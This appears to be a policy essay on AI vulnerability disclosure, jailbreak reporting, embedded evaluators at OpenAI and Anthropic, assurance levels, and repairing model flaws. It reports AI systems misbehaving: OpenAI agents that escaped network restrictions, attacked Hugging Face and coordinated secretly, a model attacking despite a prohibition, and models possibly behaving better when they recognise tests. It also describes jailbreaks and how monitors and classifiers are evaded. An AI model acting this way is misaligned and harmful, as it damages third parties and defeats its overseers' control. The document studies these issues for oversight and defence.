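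The case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests that the problem can change quickly. Its maintainers stopped paying for reports in February 2026 after months of junk. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had gone. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Reporters used AI for almost all of the reports. Ending payments may have driven away the worst reporters, but AI tools were also improving and the project had changed its reporting platform, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement.

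Better reports didn't reduce maintainers' work. If 15% of reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities, maintainers who receive 200 reports have 30 vulnerabilities to fix and 170 other reports to read, some of which describe lesser bugs. According to the curl blog, some projects will struggle unless they find more maintainers.

Companies have responded by asking for proof that is quick to check. Anthropic closes AI-written reports that the sender hasn't validated, and requires a working demonstration. SecurityWeek reported that Google now prefers short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the bug, because its own tools can write the explanation. For AI flaws, the equivalent would be a list of prompts, the expected answers and the claimed error rate, in a form the company can run automatically. Staff would then need to read only the reports whose failures reappeared in that run. A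 specialist would still need to judge answers on dangerous subjects.

Inviting only trusted researchers would also reduce the noise, but it would exclude the pharmacist, who has never reported a flaw before. A company could instead keep a public channel and put reports without a runnable test in a slower queue. Reports of immediate danger should skip that queue, since a frightened parent is unlikely to attach a test.

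### Flaws that affect several companies

Models with similar training data or designs often share flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. If she tells only one company, the others may never hear of it. If she tells all five, they may disagree about how serious it is and ask her to delay publication for different lengths of time. If one company announces the flaw early, it could expose the other four companies' customers.

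Software has coordinators such as CERT/CC for this situation, and a shared catalogue called CVE gives each vulnerability a number so people can tell when they are discussing the same one. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced the coordination platform CERT/CC had hosted since 2020 with one it runs itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

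The White House launched another US scheme, Gold Eagle, in July 2026 to coordinate repairs of software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It is not designed for flaws in AI models themselves, so it is not an AI version of CERT/CC. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

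The AI Disclosure Coordination Center proposed in 2025 would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time.

Several existing bodies could take on part of this job. CERT/CC has the most experience of bringing rival companies together, and FLARE-AI can already prepare reports for it. But Longpre and colleagues found only two vulnerabilities related to machine learning in the CVE catalogue, and CERT/CC would need outside specialists to judge a model's answer about biology or a dose it gives in Swahili. CISA has a government's resources, though a researcher in another country might hesitate to give a US agency a working jailbreak. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind,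 share information under an agreement. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* once proposed something close to this, a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and remedies. However, the Forum belongs to the companies whose flaws are in question, and many smaller developers are not members.

CERT/CC seems the best place to start, with specialists on call and the Forum as one route for its warnings. Waiting for a new institution would leave the coordinating to individual researchers.

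### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the current system works especially badly for jailbreaks. They say that many developers provide no official route for reports, that the bounty programmes that do accept them require indefinite secrecy, and that developers grade reports against criteria nobody else can see. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for developers. Even with his contacts, he finds that companies dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

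They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, and someone harmed later could use that record to argue negligence. The motive is plausible, but they do not show that it caused any particular company to ignore a report.

They write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. This seems too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers the public a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. But a form does not guarantee a reply, fair grading or permission to publish, so most of their criticism still applies.

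They ask developers to make four changes now:

- limit secrecy to full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers warn governments and other affected companies;
- publish the criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm;
- share data on jailbreaks and remedies with other developers.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at the same time, and pay and credit the researchers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

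Anthropic has shown that some of this is practical. Its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and there is no equivalent programme for biological jailbreaks.

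The clearinghouse has a security problem that FLARE-AI avoids. To grade jailbreaks, it would have to store working examples, and an intruder could steal them all. It could reduce this risk by deleting the prompts and harmful answers once every affected company had confirmed its repair, and keeping only a general description and the dates.

### How long to wait before publishing

A delay before publication is most useful when the company can fix the flaw quickly and attackers are unlikely to find it on their own. AI has made attackers more likely to find software flaws on their own. The curl blog warns that criminals can use the same tools as everyone else and find the same bugs before maintainers have fixed them.

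One response is to shorten the delay before disclosure. When Anthropic finds vulnerabilities in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released. Yet participants in its private jailbreak bounty may not disclose even a resolved jailbreak without its consent. This difference is partly justified, because a repair may block one version of a jailbreak but leave similar ones working, so the details of an old jailbreak can help someone build a new one. That is a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but not to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the company took to respond.

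Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluator Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that malicious people could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. These include universal jailbreaks. Transluce puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, "behavioral flaws". The dosing error belongs there because keeping it secret would not protect parents from anyone.

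Somebody also has to decide when the delay ends. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan that lets software maintainers decide who first learns of flaws AI finds in their software. Maintainers know best how long a fix will take. But if AI developers had the same control over reports about their own models, they could postpone an embarrassing publication indefinitely. Fixing the publication date at the start prevents this, and Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders has greatly sped up software patches. A company that needs longer could ask a coordinator for an extension and explain what it has done to protect users in the meantime.

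When several companies share a flaw, one slow company shouldn't be able to hold up publication. On the agreed date, the researcher could publish the type of flaw, its frequency, its severity and the names of the companies that have fixed it. If the flaw is dangerous, she could leave out the prompts that trigger it until every company has fixed it, or permanently if they would help someone attack the next model.

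## How appointed evaluators review a company's safety claims

Researchers who use a model as ordinary customers can report what it does. An appointed evaluator can also examine why the company thinks the model is safe, because she is allowed to see evidence that the public cannot. She takes a claim by the developer and reports how well the evidence supports it.

### Testing a claim

Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot claims that it gives safe doses in every language it supports. An evaluator can't check this claim directly, so she lists what would have to be true for it to hold. The company must have tested every language with questions like the ones parents ask, asked them often enough for rare errors to appear, and tested the same version that parents use. She looks for evidence on each point and asks the company for whatever is missing. Then she reports how confident she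 is in the claim and what she couldn't check. If nobody tested Swahili, she can say that the company has not supported its claim, even if she never sees a wrong dose.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers themselves to list and defend the assumptions behind their safety claims. Developers typically assume that they have thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm, that their test tasks are a fair substitute for real ones, and that their testers have brought out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well.

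Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should organise their work around verifying or falsifying its safety claims, and should report publicly. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a day later, sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely, each of which requires different evidence.

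| Claim | What would count against it | Where an evaluator could look |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which the model scored better by evading oversight | Training tasks, reward signals, versions saved during training |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | A realistic test in which the model tries it | The developer's tests and the evaluator's own |
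| No model attempted subversion during internal use | A single attempt | Records of what the company's AI agents did |
| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | An attempt that left no sign in the model's written reasoning | Experiments that give a model a motive to hide its reasoning |

All four claims are easier to disprove than to prove. A single attempt refutes the claim about internal use, but finding none means little if the records are incomplete. The claim about detection also supports the two above it, because clean test results or records are much less reassuring if models can hide their reasoning.

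The main weakness of claim-based review is that nobody examines what the developer doesn't claim. For example, an evaluator who only checks the doses the chatbot gives would not notice that it tells parents to delay calling an ambulance. A company could therefore do well by claiming very little. Apollo partly avoids this by choosing the claims itself, and METR has argued that outsiders should also do their own assessments of threats the developer may not have considered.

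### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can endorse the same claim after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

At *AAL-1*, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them, so their conclusions are sound only if that information is accurate. Those conclusions mostly apply only to the system they examined. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than about a year behind the best.

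At *AAL-2*, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. They would examine the models, how staff use unreleased models, and how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

At *AAL-3*, auditors would assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and processes. At *AAL-4*, they could rule out any deception large enough to affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. One obstacle is that an AAL-4 auditor would need a way to establish that the model she tested is the one the company's staff use, even if the company were lying. An AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's word for this.

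How long auditors stay matters because their findings can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors could review slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change constantly. If the medicines company switched to a new model, the old finding about safe doses would lapse until someone repeated the tests.

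### From finished models to embedded evaluators

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were finished or nearly so. The public list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes model by model, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Developers usually gave evaluators remote access to a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, shortly before release.

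*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. METR was now judging a written case about risk, which included evidence about the company as well as the model.

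Evaluators next looked at how companies use AI themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts METR's March test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, which took one employee three weeks, as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

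The break-in at Hugging Face then changed the debate. On 11 July 2026 an intruder exploited a vulnerability in the company's systems, harvested credentials and moved through its network. On 16 July the public learned that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. On 21 July it learned that the system consisted of OpenAI models that had got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents worked together by exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

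Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also gives three broader reasons why such tests are not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Second, many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Third, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

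The argument about timing seems right, because a test just before release cannot prevent an attack that happens months earlier. But embedded evaluators might not have prevented it either. They might have been studying a different training run, or trusted the same restrictions that OpenAI's staff trusted. Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess training runs by examining intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. A developer could share some of this remotely, so the case for earlier evaluation is stronger than the case for placing evaluators in the developer's offices. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in arguing for them.

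After the incident, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. To read all 70,000 messages in six eight-hour days, each researcher would have had to read about eight a minute, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends arranging access in advance, so that evaluators already know the systems when an incident happens.

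### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others published AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what would make such arrangements credible.

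The signatories want companies to embed several independent organisations, let them report where they disagree, and protect them from retaliation for unwelcome findings. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They should be able to speak to relevant staff one to one and to publish their findings and evidence. The company could redact material, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

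METR was already working inside Anthropic when the letter appeared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and use of AI. METR had much deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but used it only to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to audit the whole company.

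On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will assess its four claims about subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. A separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring has only preliminary agreement.
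- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. It wants to know how well they detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This arrangement may well make the models safer, but it is closer to lending OpenAI expertise than to reviewing its claims. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

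### Who may see, publish and redact

The terms of three of these arrangements are public in enough detail to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Internal research data, the private risk report, staff in interviews | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
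| Can publish | Conclusions, and evidence that Anthropic does not redact | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | A report covering released models only |
| Company's redaction right | Any non-public information | May request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | May request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
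| Can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

All three evaluators can tell readers that material has been removed and whether it matters. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency". Without it, a company could remove the evidence for a worrying conclusion and make the evaluator look careless. But the redaction rights are broader than the AI Evaluator Forum wanted. The phrase "any non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to see.

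The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious problem. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, starting in early December. The argument for embedding evaluators is largely that models can do harm before release, yet Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds in a model at that stage. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee. A board committee is better than no reader, and it can question OpenAI's executives, but outsiders will not know what it read.

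Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason to want this, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. However, some of the most useful things employees know, such as which warnings their managers ignored, may not be recorded in any document. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which at least makes refusing less comfortable.

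If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is likely to deter anyone who wants to raise a concern privately. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

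Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting the company's commitments under a White House accord, which is a different standard from Altman's promise. The pilots may still produce useful findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

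Evaluators also have to limit which of their own staff can see confidential information. METR (2026) uses six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are useful because evaluators can be attacked. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

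### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, it compared the redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer's attempts to game the review.

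Revisions make it harder for readers to tell what a review achieved. If a company corrects its argument before publication, the public may see a sound report and a mild review and never learn how weak the first version was. METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the original and updated versions of two Anthropic reports and advising readers to consult its review of the original.

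One of those reports covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it considered several supporting claims weak, and was concerned that the model might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

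The other review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that emerged afterwards, including METR's own tests of the model.

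In both cases, METR's agreement depended partly on what had happened since release. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but nobody has it when a company is deciding whether to release one. These reviews are therefore better evidence of whether Anthropic's decisions turned out well than of whether its arguments justified them at the time.

### How much METR's agreement is worth

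In its review of automated research, METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but did not endorse Anthropic's case for it. METR relied instead on signs that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key fields. That evidence covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models but gives little assurance about stronger ones, so a company can't reuse it for the next release as it might reuse evidence that its safeguards worked.

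In the sabotage review, METR had the impression that Opus 4.6 might misbehave in other minor ways that nobody had yet detected. The chance of missing something affects how much an evaluator's agreement is worth. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the risk is low before reading the review, and that METR would agree with the company 95% of the time when the risk really is low. Let m be the chance that METR would agree even though the risk is higher. After METR agrees, the reader's confidence should be:

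P(low | METR agrees) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × m)

In this invented example, the reader's confidence rises to about 97% if METR would miss a higher risk only one time in ten (m = 0.1), but only to about 86% if METR would miss it six times in ten (m = 0.6). An evaluator should therefore report whether it found a problem and how likely it was to find one if one existed.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's arguments is more useful than its agreement with Anthropic's conclusions, because the criticism identifies what Anthropic has yet to show and doesn't depend on METR's ability to detect every danger. Readers can also check much of the criticism against Anthropic's public reports.

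### The November 2026 assessment: a conclusion without most of its evidence

On 5 November METR published two documents about how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

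METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it made the estimate sound further below two than it was, and readers could not have known this without an evaluator who had seen the private version.

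The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave METR's own estimate. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

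Bot Mutiny reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, other causes alone would have increased it by about 20%.

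METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and it may even be a safety reason, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could help everyone do it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing it.

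Readers can infer that progress has probably sped up. Even the lowest alternative estimate is above one, and METR reached its conclusion after eleven weeks with access to data that Anthropic's competitors and critics do not have. METR still published a conclusion that many people found alarming, despite the redactions. It also saw the missing evidence and took it into account, so readers would be wrong to assume that this evidence must be worse than what METR described.

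Readers have much less evidence for judging how dangerous the acceleration is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's finding of no clear bottlenecks as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, fully automated self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone else might expect bottlenecks to appear later. The redacted evidence might help settle such a disagreement, though perhaps only a little, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

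In its *Frontier Risk Report* from earlier in the year, METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A reader who disagreed with METR could go through the argument and find the step they disputed. In November, by contrast, such a reader often had to choose between METR's judgement and their own without seeing the evidence.

If a second evaluator independently read the same ambiguous, unredacted evidence and reached the same conclusion as METR, the public would have better grounds for accepting it, and Anthropic would not have to publish any more. The AI Evaluator Forum supports this in its letter, asking companies to embed several organisations and let them explain their differences. The second team would need to form its view before reading METR's, or it might defer to the team that had spent eleven weeks on the question.

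Anthropic could also agree to publish some of the redacted evidence later. Information about how a company speeds up its research loses commercial value as competitors discover the same methods, so a redaction justified in November 2026 may not be justified a year later. METR could keep a list of what Anthropic removed and ask the company to reconsider each item on a fixed date.

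## How failures are repaired and the repairs checked

When the pharmacist reported wrong doses in Swahili, the deployer of the medicines chatbot stopped it from giving doses in that language, and the developer retrained the model. They had other options, which differ in how fast they work, what else they affect and who can carry them out.

### The available repairs

The speeds below are rough and apply to a system that runs on a company's own servers.

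| Repair | What it changes | Speed | Side effects | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The standing text a model reads before each conversation | Minutes to hours | The model may ignore the text or apply it too widely | Deployer or developer, each for its own product |
| Filters | What reaches the model or the user | Hours to weeks | Harmless requests get blocked; answers cost more | Deployer or developer |
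| Retraining | The model's weights | Weeks or longer | Unrelated behaviour may change | Developer; a deployer only if it can fine-tune the model |
| Narrower permissions | The tools, files and networks an AI agent can use | Hours to days | The agent can do less useful work | Whoever runs the agent |
| Restricted access | Who can use the system, or one of its abilities | Hours to days | Honest users lose out or must prove who they are | Whoever runs the service |
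| Rollback | Which version people use | Minutes to hours, if an old version is ready | Old flaws return | Developer; a deployer if the old version is still on offer |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the system | Minutes to hours | Users lose everything the system did well | Deployer for the product, developer for the model |

An outsider cannot make any of these changes to a model on someone else's servers. Even where a regulator can order a withdrawal, the company has to carry it out.

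The easiest repair for the chatbot would be to instruct it to state every liquid dose in millilitres, which avoids the confusion between spoons. But a parent who owns only a kitchen spoon would have to convert the dose, and the chatbot might sometimes ignore the instruction. When AISI replayed the Mythos 5 attack with a written prohibition added, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Filters don't depend on the model following its instructions. OpenAI uses two for cybersecurity with GPT-5.5. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, and if it is, a slower model determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a further filter for higher-risk uses, which monitors the model's internal activations and pauses the answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI has to retrain this filter for each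 model, so the repair doesn't automatically carry over to the next release.

Narrower permissions limit the damage when a model still misbehaves. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and restricted the model's network and tool access. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI also restricts access by user. It can move a suspicious account to stricter settings or ban it, and it gives verified security researchers abilities that the public doesn't have. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is imprecise, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

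Companies can combine fast and slow repairs, as the chatbot's deployer and developer did. But the temporary measure could become permanent because it has ended the complaints, leaving Swahili-speaking parents with a phone number instead of the chatbot everyone else has.

Public records provide little evidence about which repairs work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them. They had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions to an existing taxonomy. They caution that a reported response may be only an announcement, and does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it reduced harm.

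### Why there is seldom a small patch

A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, and can explain why the change works. Nobody can repair a language model's error with the word "tablespoon" this way, because the error comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and the same weights produce the correct answers in English. Retraining only makes better answers more likely, and the improvement may not extend to a question worded differently.

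Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on the problem of images altered to fool classifiers, with little progress. Conventional computing has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a class of weakness in processors. In these cases, the industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out, and adds layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class too, and each working attack as one instance of it. A company that receives a report of a jailbreak would then look for other attacks in the same class before closing the report.

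OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and retests. According to the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected that further work would uncover similar ones.

Some flaws in AI products can be patched exactly, because much of the product is ordinary software. The holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were partly software flaws, which may be why OpenAI could fix them within one business day. It is therefore worth finding out which part of a system has failed before retraining the model.

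Failures are hardest to repair in models whose weights have been released, because people can run their own copies and leave out any filter or instruction the developer recommends. A corrected version does not replace the copies already downloaded. Honest users can still benefit from it, as a clinic could by installing a version that gives correct doses in Swahili, but someone who wants the old model for its dangerous abilities will keep it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that developers cannot mitigate vulnerabilities in open models after release.

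The protection then has to be in the weights from the start. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone with suitable data might be able to train the missing ability back in.

### What an outsider can bring to a repair

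The pharmacist cannot change the model, but she can give the developer much of what it needs to change the model well. Her flaw report already serves as a *reproduction* because it lists the exact questions and how often the model fails on them.

Her 200 questions and the correct answers are also a *test set*. She should give the company only half of them and keep the rest for the retest.

A *diagnosis* narrows down the cause of a failure. A reviewer might notice that the model makes errors with syrups but never with tablets, which suggests that the problem lies in the words for spoons rather than in the model's knowledge of medicine. Evaluators with deeper access can narrow the cause down further. In 2025, AISI could read the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors, which helped it find their weaknesses more efficiently.

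She can also propose a *candidate fix*, such as the instruction to use millilitres. Outsiders often know things about users that the developer doesn't, such as whether parents in Dar es Salaam own a dosing syringe. But they usually can't try a fix on the real system, so the developer has to build and test it.

The last contribution is the *retest*. If the pharmacist designed the fix, someone else should do at least part of the retest, because she now has a reason to want a good result.

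### The government institutes' work in 2025

The best-documented repairs involving outsiders come from voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that in May 2025 AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results.

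AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. End-to-end testing was especially useful because it exposed places where harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone would have missed. OpenAI also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and tested later versions of its monitoring against them.

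By the end of this period AISI could still find universal attacks, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off its automatic bans for the test. With the bans on, an attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. The repairs made attacks slower and easier to detect but still possible, which may be the most anyone can achieve against a class of flaw that can't be patched.

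CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to attackers, because other protections stood in the way. Further analysis showed that an attack on the AI model could get around those protections. Combined with the holes, this could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, the holes might have been given low priority for repair.

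Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that guard its models against jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some flaws individually, including ways of using hidden instructions to get past a classifier. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard to address the underlying class of weakness. Restructuring takes much more work than blocking one attack, but it is the response that Sinha and colleagues' argument supports.

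The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew whether each change to an attack had brought it closer to success. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic concluded that long collaborations find more complicated flaws than single evaluations do.

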